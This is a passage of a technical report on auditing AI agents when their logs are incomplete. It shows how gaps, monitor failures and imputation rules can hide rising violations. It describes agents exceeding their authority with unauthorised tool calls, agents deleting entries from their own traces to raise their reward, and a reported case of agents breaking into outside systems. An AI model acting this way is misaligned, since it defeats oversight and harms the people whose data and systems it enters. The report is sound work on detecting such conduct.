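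### Eight weeks of refunds

The table below continues the refund example for eight weeks of 1,000 runs each. The second column contains the true number of violations, which nobody at the shop knows.

| Week | Violations | Recorded violations | Incomplete records | Rate if marked compliant | Rate if dropped | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 60 | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.8% to 7.8% |
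| 2 | 28 | 18 | 68 | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.8% to 8.6% |
| 3 | 37 | 18 | 77 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% to 9.5% |
| 4 | 45 | 18 | 85 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% to 10.3% |
| 5 | 54 | 18 | 94 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% to 11.2% |
| 6 | 62 | 18 | 102 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% to 12.0% |
| 7 | 71 | 18 | 111 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% to 12.9% |
| 8 | 80 | 18 | 120 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% to 13.8% |

The true violation rate quadruples, but the rate under benign imputation stays at 1.8% every week. Complete-case analysis, which drops the incomplete runs, does little better: its rate rises from 1.9% (18 of 940) to 2.0% (18 of 880), a change readers would probably attribute to chance. The log missed 2 of the 20 violations in week 1 (10%) and 62 of the 80 in week 8 (78%).

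The number of incomplete records does change. It doubles from 6% of runs to 12%, and a standard test for the difference between two shares gives

z = (0.12 − 0.06) / √(0.09 × 0.91 × 2/1,000) ≈ 4.7

where 0.09 is the average of the two shares. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

A higher missing share doesn't prove that violations have increased, however. In the table, 58 compliant runs lose their records every week, so all of the growth comes from violations. But the log for week 8 would look the same if the agent had broken the rule 20 times and a faulty server had destroyed the records of 118 compliant runs. The worst-case bounds allow for both explanations, so the change between week 1 and week 8 could be anything from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 12. An auditor who reports only these bounds can't claim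 that the rate drifted or that it held steady.

Rechecking a random sample can settle the question. The auditor draws 30 of the 120 incomplete runs from week 8, investigates each one and finds 15 violations. The estimate for the week is

(18 + 120 × 15/30) / 1,000 = 7.8%

The 95% interval for 15 in 30 is 31% to 69%, which puts the week's violation rate between about 5.6% and 10.0%. The follow-up in week 1 put that week's rate at no more than 2.8%, so the rate has clearly risen. The 33 confirmed violations (18 recorded and 15 recovered) are also enough on their own to put the shop over its 3% limit.

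The auditor could not have relied on the week 1 follow-up instead of doing a new check. That follow-up found 1 violation in 30 damaged runs, and applying the same rate to the 120 incomplete runs in week 8 would give 4 violations and a weekly rate of 2.2%. A small check every week would be more useful than one large check at the start. If the auditor rechecked ten incomplete runs a week, those ten would contain an average of 0.3 violations in week 1, 1.5 in week 2, 2.5 in week 3 and 3.2 in week 4.

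### A cumulative-sum alarm with gaps

Gaps cause the same problem for a monitor that watches for drift within a run. Many such monitors use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from factory quality control that adds up small deviations until they amount to something. In the version for detecting increases, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) presents it, each new value xᵢ updates a running sum:

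Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

Here μ₀ is the normal average and k is the slack, a small allowance that pulls the sum back towards zero when there is no drift. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold h. Reducing the slack or the threshold catches drift sooner but causes more false alarms.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses a CUSUM on agents' steps because, when drift is slow, each step looks close to normal and a monitor with a short memory may never react.

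Suppose a monitor scores each of the refund agent's steps 1 if it looks suspicious and 0 if it looks normal, with μ₀ = 0, a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 2.2. In one run of eight steps, the monitor returns nothing for steps 3, 5 and 6 and scores the other five steps 1. The sum depends on how the software handles the gaps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
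| Score | 1 | 1 | gap | 1 | gap | gap | 1 | 1 |
| Sum if gaps leave it unchanged | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Sum if gaps score 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sum if gaps repeat the last score | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The alarm goes off at step 8 if the monitor holds the sum constant during gaps, but never if it scores gaps as 0, even though every step it managed to score was suspicious. Each zero lowers the sum, because the slack subtracts half a point for a step that nobody examined. If every second step were a gap, the sum would keep moving between 0.5 and 0, however long the run lasted and however badly the agent behaved.

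*Monitoring data quality for telehealth systems in the presence of missing data* (2018) notes that traditional control charts assume complete data and that missing values are usually filled in. The study instead adapted a chart to work with however many measurements arrived. The method in *Adaptive Partially-Observed Sequential Change Detection and Isolation* (2022) also updates its alarm statistics using only observed data.

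The most obvious drawback of holding the sum is delay. With the same suspicious conduct and no gaps, the alarm would have come at step 5. The three gaps delayed it by three steps, and the agent may have paid the refund in the meantime. Dubey compared a monitor that builds up evidence over several steps with one that judges each step alone. The cumulative monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when a run had at most three steps left after the failure began, and 40 points higher when it had nine or more. In one outside collection of failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the failure starting. A few gaps in such a run could delay the alarm until after the run has ended.

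Holding can also cause false alarms if the logger mostly loses harmless steps. Suppose 30% of a healthy agent's steps look mildly suspicious, so that the average score is 0.3, below the slack of 0.5. If the logger drops half the normal steps and none of the suspicious ones, the average among the remaining steps rises to 0.46, and the sum will reach the threshold by chance much more often. The sum also keeps its old value through a long gap, so the next alarm may be based largely on events from hours earlier.

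Gaps are most serious when the missing steps are the suspicious ones. If the monitor fails on every bad step and scores every good one, the sum stays at zero whether or not the software holds it steady during gaps. The shop therefore needs a separate alarm for the gaps themselves. Dubey's monitors could not detect the seven runs that ended silently before the work was done, but a simple check for an answer in the final step caught them all.

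### The missing share as a drift signal

KV, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link*, work out how much evidence a gap should contribute. They study a factory sensor that reports over an unreliable wireless link, where the fault that makes a machine vibrate may also make the link worse. Their CUSUM adds the log of a likelihood ratio at each attempt to send a measurement. For a failed attempt, the addition is

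log(probability of a loss after the change / probability of a loss before it)

If losses are equally likely before and after the change, the log-likelihood ratio for a gap is log 1, or zero, and leaving the sum unchanged is correct. If losses become more likely after the change, each gap should raise the sum. Suppose the refund agent loses 6% of its records in normal weeks and would lose 12% after a particular fault. Each lost record then adds 0.69 to the sum, and each surviving record subtracts 0.07 before the auditor reads it.

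The method requires the auditor to know both loss rates, which is realistic for a radio link but much less so for a new fault in an agent. It also assumes that a loss depends only on whether the change has happened, not on the value of the lost measurement. It doesn't cover a violation that destroys its own record, but it gives a good reason to chart the losses.

A simple weekly chart of incomplete records is enough to detect the drift at the refund shop. The auditor treats 60 incomplete records a week as normal. Chance alone gives this count a standard deviation of about 7.5, so the auditor uses a slack of 4 and a threshold of 30. The running sum is 0 in week 1, 4 in week 2, 17 in week 3 and 38 in week 4, which raises an alarm when the true violation rate is 4.5%. A chart of recorded violations with a normal level of 18 would stay at zero for all eight weeks.

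Normal levels are hard to choose, because a single week is a poor basis and the agent may already have started to change. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models' decline over long conversations began at the first turn, which left no earlier period to serve as a reference. In the same study, a CUSUM with settings developed on one model detected only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with a second model and 1 of 18 with a third. Dubey also found that a monitor calibrated on one model raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs by another, but worked well once recalibrated. The shop should therefore expect to set new baselines whenever it changes the model behind its agent, and it can't use the alarm to determine whether conduct changed during the switch.

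Sometimes the main change in a model's conduct is in the share of questions it leaves unanswered. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on 1,506 opinion questions in March and June 2023. The model answered 97.6% in March but only 22.1% in June, because it had begun refusing to give opinions. Someone who tracked only the content of the answers would have compared about 1,470 opinions with about 330 and missed the biggest difference between the two dates.

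The share can also jump because the measuring tool has stopped working. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals by matching patterns in the replies. When the provider moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the researchers had to write an almost entirely new set of patterns. The old set would probably have missed many refusals. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the refusal policy among the things that can drift after deployment, along with the model, its tools and its users' requests. An alarm on the missing share should therefore start an investigation into all of these.

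A chart of incomplete records also works only if the auditor can tell which records are incomplete. An action that leaves no trace in any log adds nothing to the count. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, estimates the number of such actions with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the shop's tool gateway recorded 900 payments, a second log recorded 800, and 720 appear in both. The gateway captured 90% of the payments in the second log. If it also captured 90% of all payments, there were 1,000 in total. The two logs contain 980 different payments, so 20 would be in neither.

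The calculation assumes that the logs lose records independently of each other. Theodoro's live test replayed agents' recorded sessions while restarting the components that forward the logs. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%). The test excluded another 23 planned runs because of integrity problems. Counting those as misses would lower the result to 269 of 300 (89.7%), too low to show that the method meets its 90% target.

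The method did much worse when losses depended on the action. In a simulation, Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that one of the three logs could not record. The share of intervals that contained the true value fell to 19%, but the intervals barely widened. So if an agent drifted towards actions that are hard to log, this estimate would become wrong without any warning.

### Repeating the last known value

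When a score is missing, a monitoring dashboard can repeat the last one. Medical statisticians call this last observation carried forward, and they used it for decades when patients left a trial early. According to *The impact of analytic method on interpretation of outcomes*, the method assumes that dropout is unrelated to the outcome and that a patient's condition stays constant from the last visit to the end of the trial. An auditor looking for drift has little basis for the second assumption, because the audit is meant to check whether the agent's behavior changed.

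Carrying the last value forward can make patients' conditions look more stable than they were. *Stability of remission rates in a 3-year follow-up* tracked people who had received hospital treatment for depression. With this method, 43% appeared to stay in remission throughout, compared with 36% among patients observed at every visit. The smaller figure could also be biased, since patients who kept coming may differ from those who stopped, but part of the difference arose because repeated values cannot show a relapse.

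Researchers used to defend repeating a patient's last score as cautious. It is cautious when patients are expected to improve, because those who leave early get no credit for later progress. *Missing Data Approaches in eHealth Research* points out that this fails when a treatment is meant to slow a decline, as with Alzheimer's disease, because it hides any decline after patients leave. An audit for drift resembles an Alzheimer's trial. The direction of the error also depends on which group has more missing data. *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial* reports that patients in both groups were improving but the placebo group had more missing data. Repeating old scores therefore made the placebo group look worse and the drug look better.

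Suppose the refund shop splits its requests equally between two servers, and the agent's violation rate rises on both as in the eight-week table. The second server stops logging after week 2, when its rate was 2.8%. If the dashboard keeps using that figure for the second server, it will report an overall rate of 5.4% in week 8, the average of 8.0% and 2.8%, when the true rate is 8.0%. The rise will look little more than half its actual size.

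In the CUSUM example, repeating the last score raised the alarm at step 5, earlier than any other rule, but only because the scores before the gaps were all 1. If a monitor breaks down just as something unusual begins, the last score before the gap is probably a 0, and repeating it gives the same result as benign imputation.

Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026) used the method openly in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*. They had panels of 50 language-model agents estimate the time of an event. In each round, every agent saw some of the others' previous estimates and revised its own. If an agent's request still failed after retries, the software repeated the agent's last valid estimate and marked it as a fallback. Average fallback rates ranged from zero to 3.18% across the conditions, but the rate reached 37.87% in one trial.

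Hirota and colleagues left the repeated values out when they summarised each agent's own results. But the other agents had already seen those values and adjusted to them, so repeating them affected the experiment as well as its analysis. It also made a failed agent look like one that had settled on an answer, and the study was partly measuring whether panels settle. Counting all the repeated values changed none of the main classifications. Hirota and colleagues rightly add that such checks cannot show what the agents would have answered if their requests had succeeded.

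### Mixed models and dropout models

Medical trials now often use mixed models, which avoid filling in a single value for each gap. A mixed model fits an average trend to all the recorded values and gives each patient, or each server, its own departure from that trend:

y_it = (a + aᵢ) + (b + bᵢ) × t + error

Here y_it is the score of server i in week t, a and b are the average starting level and slope, and aᵢ and bᵢ are server i's departures from those averages. When a server stops logging, the model uses that server's earlier scores and the trend at the other servers. This is better than analysing each week separately with the remaining data, because the groups that remain may no longer be comparable, as *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* explains.

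Mixed models normally assume that the data are missing at random (MAR). *A review of RCTs in four medical journals* looked at trials that measured quality of life and found that none of the papers using a mixed model discussed this assumption. The models also need repeated measurements of the same thing, such as weekly results on a fixed set of test tasks. They are of little use for the 1,000 customer requests in each week of the table, because a damaged run has no earlier verdicts on the same request.

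If an agent's declining conduct causes its record to stop, statisticians call the dropout informative, and the data are missing not at random (MNAR). In 1994 Diggle and Kenward proposed a model for this case that includes the missing score itself among the possible causes of dropout. For an agent's run, let qₖ be the probability that the record stops at step k, and yₖ the score at that step:

log[qₖ/(1 − qₖ)] = a + b × yₖ₋₁ + c × yₖ

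If b and c are both zero, dropout is completely random with respect to the scores. If only c is zero, dropout depends on the previous score, which is in the log, so the data are missing at random (MAR). If c is not zero, dropout depends on a score nobody has seen.

Estimating c is difficult because yₖ is missing in exactly the runs that stop at step k. The model therefore assumes a shape for the distribution of scores, usually a bell curve. If the recorded scores look like a bell curve with its upper end cut off, auditors using the model infer that high scores are missing. But the scores may never have followed a bell curve, and auditors can't tell from the log whether they did. Yes-or-no verdicts, like those in the refund audit, have no such shape to compare.

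Pattern-mixture models group cases by what is missing and make an explicit assumption about each group. The weighted average used for week 1 of the refund audit, with p_obs for the recorded runs and p_mis for the rest, is a simple example. An auditor can apply it to all eight weeks by assuming, for instance, that damaged runs break the rule ten times as often as recorded runs. The estimate then rises from 2.9% in week 1 to 4.3% in week 8 because more runs are damaged. That is still well below 8.0%, since the damaged runs also broke the rule more often as the weeks went on. In week 8 they broke it about 25 times as often as the recorded runs, a ratio the auditor could not have learned from the log.

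Joint models assume that some hidden quantity affects both the scores and the chance of dropping out. For an agent, this might be the amount of irrelevant material that has built up in its context. Such a model can use when each record stopped as evidence about how the agent was doing. It also needs an assumption about how the hidden quantity links scores to dropout, which the recorded data cannot fully test.

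These models are most useful in a sensitivity analysis. *A review of the handling of missing longitudinal outcome data* also advises trial staff to monitor the reasons for missing data during the trial, because those reasons can be hard to establish afterwards. The server logs that would explain an agent's crash may be gone within weeks.

### Drift within a single run

An agent's conduct can also change during a run, and a damaged record usually lacks the last steps. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 tasks that each had a legitimate solution and a tempting shortcut beyond the agent's authority. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email searched a manager's mailbox for extra material. The study counts a run as drifting if it contains even one unauthorised tool call, so its drift rate is what this report calls a violation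 rate.

Different violations occurred at different points in a run. Agents read unauthorized data most often between 20% and 50% of the way through. They went beyond their assigned task, or carried on for longer than they should, mainly between 60% and 80%. Their use of forbidden tools peaked after 70%. A log missing the last third of each run would therefore still include most of the unauthorized reading but omit many of the forbidden tool calls. If a new version of the agent crashed earlier than the old one, the auditor could conclude that it had stopped using forbidden tools.

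To measure drift by position, the auditor should divide the number of violations at each step by the number of runs whose records cover that step. Suppose 100 runs reach step 25, but only 60 have records that cover it, and 6 of those show a violation there. Dividing by 100 gives 6%, which treats the 40 unrecorded runs as compliant. Dividing by 60 gives 10%, which is right if the other records stopped for unrelated reasons, but too low if the agent's conduct caused them to stop.

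Cao and colleagues' own data have few gaps. In the part of the study that ran eight models four times on every task, about 97.6% of the 20,736 planned runs were complete. The missing 2.4% can shift an overall rate by at most 2.4 percentage points, which is small next to drift rates of 43% to 61% for the most capable models. The analyses used all available runs, and comparisons between two models used only tasks with results for both.

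However, the gaps may not be evenly spread. Four tasks had no analysed runs, and if all 32 planned attempts at each failed, they account for about a quarter of the missing runs. The scoring also involves a form of benign imputation, because a program checks each tool call against a prepared list of violations and passes everything else. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the drift of capable models that find unauthorised routes nobody anticipated.

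### Evidence from real agents

The masking effect as a whole is an inference. No study appears to have followed a deployed agent for weeks, recovered its lost records and found a rise in violations that had been hidden by marking gaps as harmless. The eight-week table is a constructed example, and evidence for gradual drift in long-running agents is itself limited, given the attention the idea gets. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but that figure comes from a simulation of 847 workflows and depends on its designers' assumptions about how agents behave.

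Researchers have observed several of the conditions that masking requires. One is that a service's behavior can change within weeks. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 companies that resell access to leading models. In the first round, four returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off, and in the second round none did. Wu and colleagues also compared the resellers' answers with those of the official services. When they retested 35 of the original 36 pairs of reseller and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a warning flag.

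There is also evidence that agents can delete the record of their own misconduct. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked to, and did so unprompted when it increased their reward. Masking depends on this kind of link between violations and gaps, but a laboratory result doesn't establish how common the link is in live use or whether it grows over time.

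Researchers also analyse data in ways that could hide drift. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) tested whether agents running on GPT-4.1 performed equally well on five different days. It plotted only the successful runs and found fairly stable averages. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the study regarded as normal fluctuation. That may well be right, but averages that exclude failed runs can't show whether it is. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) treats empty replies as missing completely at random (MCAR), whether they were caused by safety refusals or rate limits. That assumption is hard to defend for refusals, because a model refuses in response to what the question contains. The study does also test its method on other patterns of missing data.

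Audits can handle gaps better without much difficulty. *TAF-MED* (2026), which tests whether models' refusals of unsafe medical requests weaken over several turns, allowed retries only for technical failures defined in advance. Its main analysis included replies cut off at the length limit. It then repeated the analysis without them and reported what changed.

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score showed no drift, and gaps cannot explain this because all 6,930 queries produced a valid answer. Daily and weekly cycles did account for about 20% of the variance in the series. The study covered one problem and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, but similar cycles would matter to an auditor whose logs fail mostly at busy hours.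 If logging failures become more frequent, a larger share of the surviving runs comes from quiet hours, and the measured rate can change even if the agent has not.

An auditor could run the missing test on a deployed agent's log. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes one agent that ran for 23 days with a log designed never to overwrite earlier entries. The software handled 714 model timeouts, about 38 per day of operation. To look for masking in a log like that, an auditor would count each week's incomplete runs, recheck a random sample of them against an outside source, and compare the violation rate in those samples with the rate in the complete runs.

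## What an audit may conclude and must report

The refund shop allows violations in at most 3% of runs and wants to know whether its agent stayed within that limit. The auditor has to answer even though some records are missing. Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer, and their professional standards have rules for it.

Financial auditors usually test a sample of a company's payments, for example by checking each one for a signed approval. If the paperwork for a sampled payment has been lost, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit sampling, allows the auditor to use other suitable evidence. If there is none, the auditor must count the payment as a deviation from the control, the procedure the company was supposed to follow (here, approval before payment).

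The auditor may replace a sampled item only if the test doesn't apply to it, so lost paperwork is not a reason to replace one. IAASA, Ireland's audit regulator, gives a cancelled cheque as an example of an item that can be replaced. There was no payment to approve, so once the auditor is satisfied that the cancellation was proper, the auditor can replace it with another cheque.

The US counterpart, *AS 2315*, is slightly more flexible. It was issued by the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Auditors should consider why they could not test an item, and should "ordinarily" count it as a deviation. When they are testing amounts of money instead of procedures, they can leave missing items unexamined if treating them all as errors would not change the conclusion, which is the same reasoning used for worst-case bounds.

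There are good reasons for the strict rule. If auditors replaced every payment that had no paperwork, their samples would represent only well-documented payments. Companies would also gain by losing the paperwork for bad payments. IAASA notes that auditors worry most about concluding that a control works better than it does.

A few missing documents can change the result of an audit that uses a small sample. In a PCAOB example, an auditor tolerates deviations in up to 5% of payments and samples 60. The auditor may accept the control if the sample contains no deviations, but probably not if it contains two or more, so two lost approval forms can make the control fail even if a manager signed both. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no deviations about 5% of the time, but two or fewer about 42% of the time.

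The deviation rate measures how often the company cannot show that it followed its own procedure. A deviation doesn't mean that anyone stole money. The PCAOB points out that a payment with no evidence of approval may still have been properly authorised.

### Qualified opinions and disclaimers

Missing evidence can also change the auditor's overall opinion of a company's accounts. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the opinion depends on how much harm the undetected errors could do. If they could be material (large enough to matter to readers) but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects of" the missing evidence. If they could be both material and pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which states that the auditor has no opinion. An adverse opinion, which states that the accounts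 are wrong, requires sufficient evidence of errors that are both material and pervasive.

Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond specific parts of the accounts, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures fundamental to readers' understanding. The international text, published in South Africa as IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised)*, has the same definition.

The auditor has to explain why the evidence was unavailable. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them, which stops a company from quoting only the favorable part.

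IAASA sets stricter steps for when the company's own management restricts the audit. The auditor must ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must normally inform the people who oversee it, such as the board, and look for other ways to get the evidence. If the auditor still can't get it and the possible errors are material and pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where the law allows, or else disclaim an opinion.

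### Applying these rules to agent records

If the refund auditor counted every damaged record as a violation, the rate for week 1 would be 7.8%, the top of the worst-case range.

Under this rule, the shop gains nothing by losing records selectively. If the auditor dropped incomplete runs instead, the shop could cut its reported rate from 1.9% to zero by losing the logs of all 18 known violations. Under the deviation rule the rate would stay at 7.8%, because a lost record counts as much as a recorded violation. During the eight weeks of drift, the rate would have risen from 7.8% to 13.8%, enough to raise an alarm, although a faulty server could have caused the same rise.

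The rule gives companies a new incentive to invent missing approvals, so its effectiveness depends on how well the approval records are protected against tampering.

The main fault of counting damaged records as violations is that it can blame the wrong party. In week 1, 58 of the 60 runs with damaged records complied with the approval rule, so nearly all the added violations are false. Suppose the shop used the PCAOB's example as its test, allowing no deviations in a random sample of 60 runs. With perfect records, an agent with 20 violations in 1,000 runs would pass about 29% of the time. With week 1's damaged records counted as deviations, it would pass less than 1% of the time. The model's developer would be blamed for the failures of a logger that the shop chose. Counting damaged records this way would also penalise agents that do long tasks, because their records have more time to fail,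 and companies that delete logs promptly to protect their customers' privacy.

A fairer approach is to judge the agent and the record-keeping separately. The shop might set a second limit that allows at most 2% of runs to lack a usable record. In week 1 the share was 6%, so the shop clearly broke that limit, whatever the agent did. A missing record should count against the agent only if it contributed to the loss, for example by using a channel the logger did not cover, deleting entries or exhausting the server's memory.

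Some faults, such as power cuts, are outside the shop's control as well. IAASA lets auditors dismiss a deviation as a one-off only if they are highly certain, after extra checks, that it does not represent the rest of the population, and it expects this to be extremely rare. An auditor could apply a similar test before excusing a power cut, by requiring the shop to show that the fault began outside its systems, interrupted other work too and has not recurred. Even if the shop is excused, the runs would remain "unknown", because the excuse provides no evidence about the agent.

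The shop's limit applies to all runs, so the auditor keeps refusals in the total instead of replacing them with other runs. The auditor does this even though a refusal, like a cancelled cheque, involves no payment that needed approval.

A qualified opinion works best when an audit covers several rules. If the log lacks a field that matters to only one of ten rules, the auditor can reach conclusions on the other nine and note an exception for the tenth. If half of all runs are missing, every rule is affected and a disclaimer is more appropriate. For a single rule, a qualified pass would mislead, because "within the 3% limit, except for the possible effects of 60 damaged records" sounds reassuring even though those records could put the rate at 7.8%.

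### Three possible conclusions

The auditor can avoid such wording by comparing the whole range of plausible violation rates with the limit:

- **Rule kept:** the highest plausible rate is at or below the limit.
- **Rule broken:** the lowest plausible rate is above the limit.
- **Not established:** the limit lies inside the range.

"Kept" and "broken" refer here to the shop's 3% limit. An agent can pay a few refunds without approval and still stay within it.

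To reach a conclusion, the auditor can take these steps:

1. Before opening the log, write down the rule, the limit and the period. Decide whether the conclusion will cover only these runs or the agent's underlying rate.
2. Calculate the worst-case range. If the conclusion covers only these runs and the range lies entirely on one side of the limit, stop.
3. Otherwise, check a random sample of the unknown runs against an outside source and recalculate the range.
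4. If the conclusion concerns the underlying rate, widen the range to allow for chance.
5. Compare the range with the limit.

Estimates that assume the data are missing at random (MAR) can appear in the report as extra information but should not narrow the range in step 3.

The table applies these steps to the refund agent.

| Subject of the conclusion | Evidence | Plausible rates | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
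| Week 1 | Log only | 1.8% to 7.8% | Not established |
| Week 1 | Log and random follow-up | 1.9% to 2.6% | Rule kept |
| The agent's underlying rate in week 1 | Log and random follow-up | 1.1% to 3.8% | Not established |
| Week 8 | Log only | 1.8% to 13.8% | Not established |
| Week 8 | Log and random follow-up | 5.6% to 10.0% | Rule broken |

An audit of the logs alone reaches the same conclusion in both weeks, even though the agent met the limit in week 1 and far exceeded it in week 8. Thirty extra checks each week are enough to tell the two weeks apart.

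A finding of "not established" needs a consequence. Otherwise, a shop could avoid a finding of "broken" by keeping poor logs. The shop should choose the consequence in advance and match it to the possible harm. A supervisor could release every large refund by hand until a follow-up settles the question. If two weeks in a row end without a conclusion, the shop could lower the amount the agent may pay. For an agent that only drafts replies, a deadline for repairing the logger might be enough.

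Some rules allow no violations, such as a ban on sending customers' card details to outsiders. One confirmed violation is enough for an audit to report such a rule as "broken", however many records are missing. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that a safety evaluation may need only a few confirmed incidents as evidence, such as a coding agent deleting a database. Because such events are rare, people can check each suspected case by hand, so the evaluator should design the search mainly to avoid missing any.

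Showing that an agent never broke an absolute ban is much harder, because the auditor must reach a verdict on every run. A sample can put an upper limit on the violation rate but can't show that it is zero. If about 3,000 randomly chosen runs contain no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the agent breaks the rule less than once in 1,000 runs.

### A one-page report

The auditor's report can fit on one page if it gives the conclusion first and then accounts for everything that was missing. The first half, filled in for week 1, might look like this.

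| Entry | Week 1 |
|---|---|
| Rule | No refund above $100 without prior approval |
| Limit | Violations in at most 3% of runs |
| Runs covered | All 1,000 on the list from the request queue |
| Runs with a verdict from the log | 940 (94%) |
| Violations found | 18 in the log, 1 in the follow-up |
| Follow-up | 30 of the 60 damaged runs, drawn at random, all settled |
| Plausible rates | 1.9% to 2.6%, best estimate 2.0% |
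| Conclusion for the week | Rule kept |
| Conclusion for the agent's underlying rate | Not established |
| Record-keeping (at most 2% of runs damaged) | Limit broken: 6% damaged |

The second half has a row for each kind of absence. The last column shows what would happen if the auditor treated that kind differently.

| Kind of absence | Runs | Cause | Rule applied | Result under another rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
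| Refusal | 40 | 25 correct, 15 mistaken | No violation | Left out of the total: 2.1%, kept. Mistaken refusals counted as violations: 3.5%, broken |
| Record stops early | 30 | Not known | Unknown, then random follow-up | All counted as violations: at least 4.8%, broken |
| Gap in the record | 30 | Not known | Unknown, then random follow-up | All counted as violations: at least 4.8%, broken |
| No approval before a payment | 18 | The agent skipped it | Violation | If supervisors could approve outside the log: not established |
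| No verdict from the judge at first | 36 | Judge failed, records complete | Retry, second judge, then a person | All counted as compliant: 1.7%, kept. All counted as violations: 5.3%, broken |
| Run excluded or never logged | 0 | None | None | No change |

The last column shows readers who disagree with a rule what result they would have reached. It also shows that more work on damaged records would be worthwhile, because their treatment decides whether the agent passes, while leaving refusals out of the total hardly matters. The auditor should also list on the page the versions of the agent, the judge and the counting rules, and the date the auditor fixed those rules.

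Researchers have proposed several forms of disclosure that overlap with this one. The drops manifest from Masters and colleagues records what a single analysis used and left out. If a company removes private data before publishing its logs, the accompanying record also states what it removed and why. Someone who wants to recalculate a score needs this detail, because the result can depend on definitions. Masters and colleagues found that the pass rate on one benchmark, MLE-Bench, was either 34.2% or 13.3% depending on how a pass was defined. But a manager cannot tell from a manifest whether the missing runs could change the decision.

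Auditors can use the graded fraction that Liu proposes, the share of runs that reached the grader, to check quickly whether the log alone can show that the agent kept the rule. The log can show this only if the known violations and the runs without a verdict together stay within the limit. In week 1 they add up to 7.8%, far above the limit. To meet the limit with the same 18 violations, the graded fraction would have to be at least 98.8%. The graded fraction does not show why verdicts are missing, so it cannot replace the table.

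Liu also recommends storing a list of known errors inside the data archive. A correction on a web page doesn't reach people who downloaded the data earlier. For the same reason, the shop should keep the auditor's page with the logs it describes.

Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, which would describe an agent system rather than one week's results. It is modelled on the short "model cards" that some developers publish about their AI models. Their auditability framework includes measures such as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of rules that can be checked using the record. These measures are most useful before an agent goes into service, when the shop can still discover that its log has no field for the refund amount. They are less useful for judging a particular week, because a system with good average coverage can still lack records of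 the few runs that matter.

### OpenAI's search of its logs

Some reviews produce a count of incidents instead of a rate. Such a count can establish little while the search continues, as OpenAI's search of its own logs in 2026 shows. On 21 July the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to a test. The investigation then found other incidents.

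On 1 August, InternetUA's *OpenAI виявили нові випадки виходу ШІ-агентів з-під контролю* (2026) summarised a Reuters report that OpenAI and outside experts were reviewing logs from earlier months. One of Reuters' sources said that the further cases were limited in scale and that there was no evidence so far that the agents had left OpenAI's network. Later that month, however, according to the Australian prime minister, OpenAI found that its agents had entered an Australian government health data portal in June.

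On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A person briefed on the matter estimated that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen by mid-September (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). The number was still growing as teams read more logs, and OpenAI said the review would take months. Outside researchers had uncovered many of the incidents before the company did.

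*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by 16 October. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the September estimate, because the two may define an incident differently. The number disclosed can be lower than the number found, which can be lower than the number that occurred. A count of incidents found so far is a lower bound unless some cases turn out to be false alarms. Calculating a violation rate would also require the number of runs searched.

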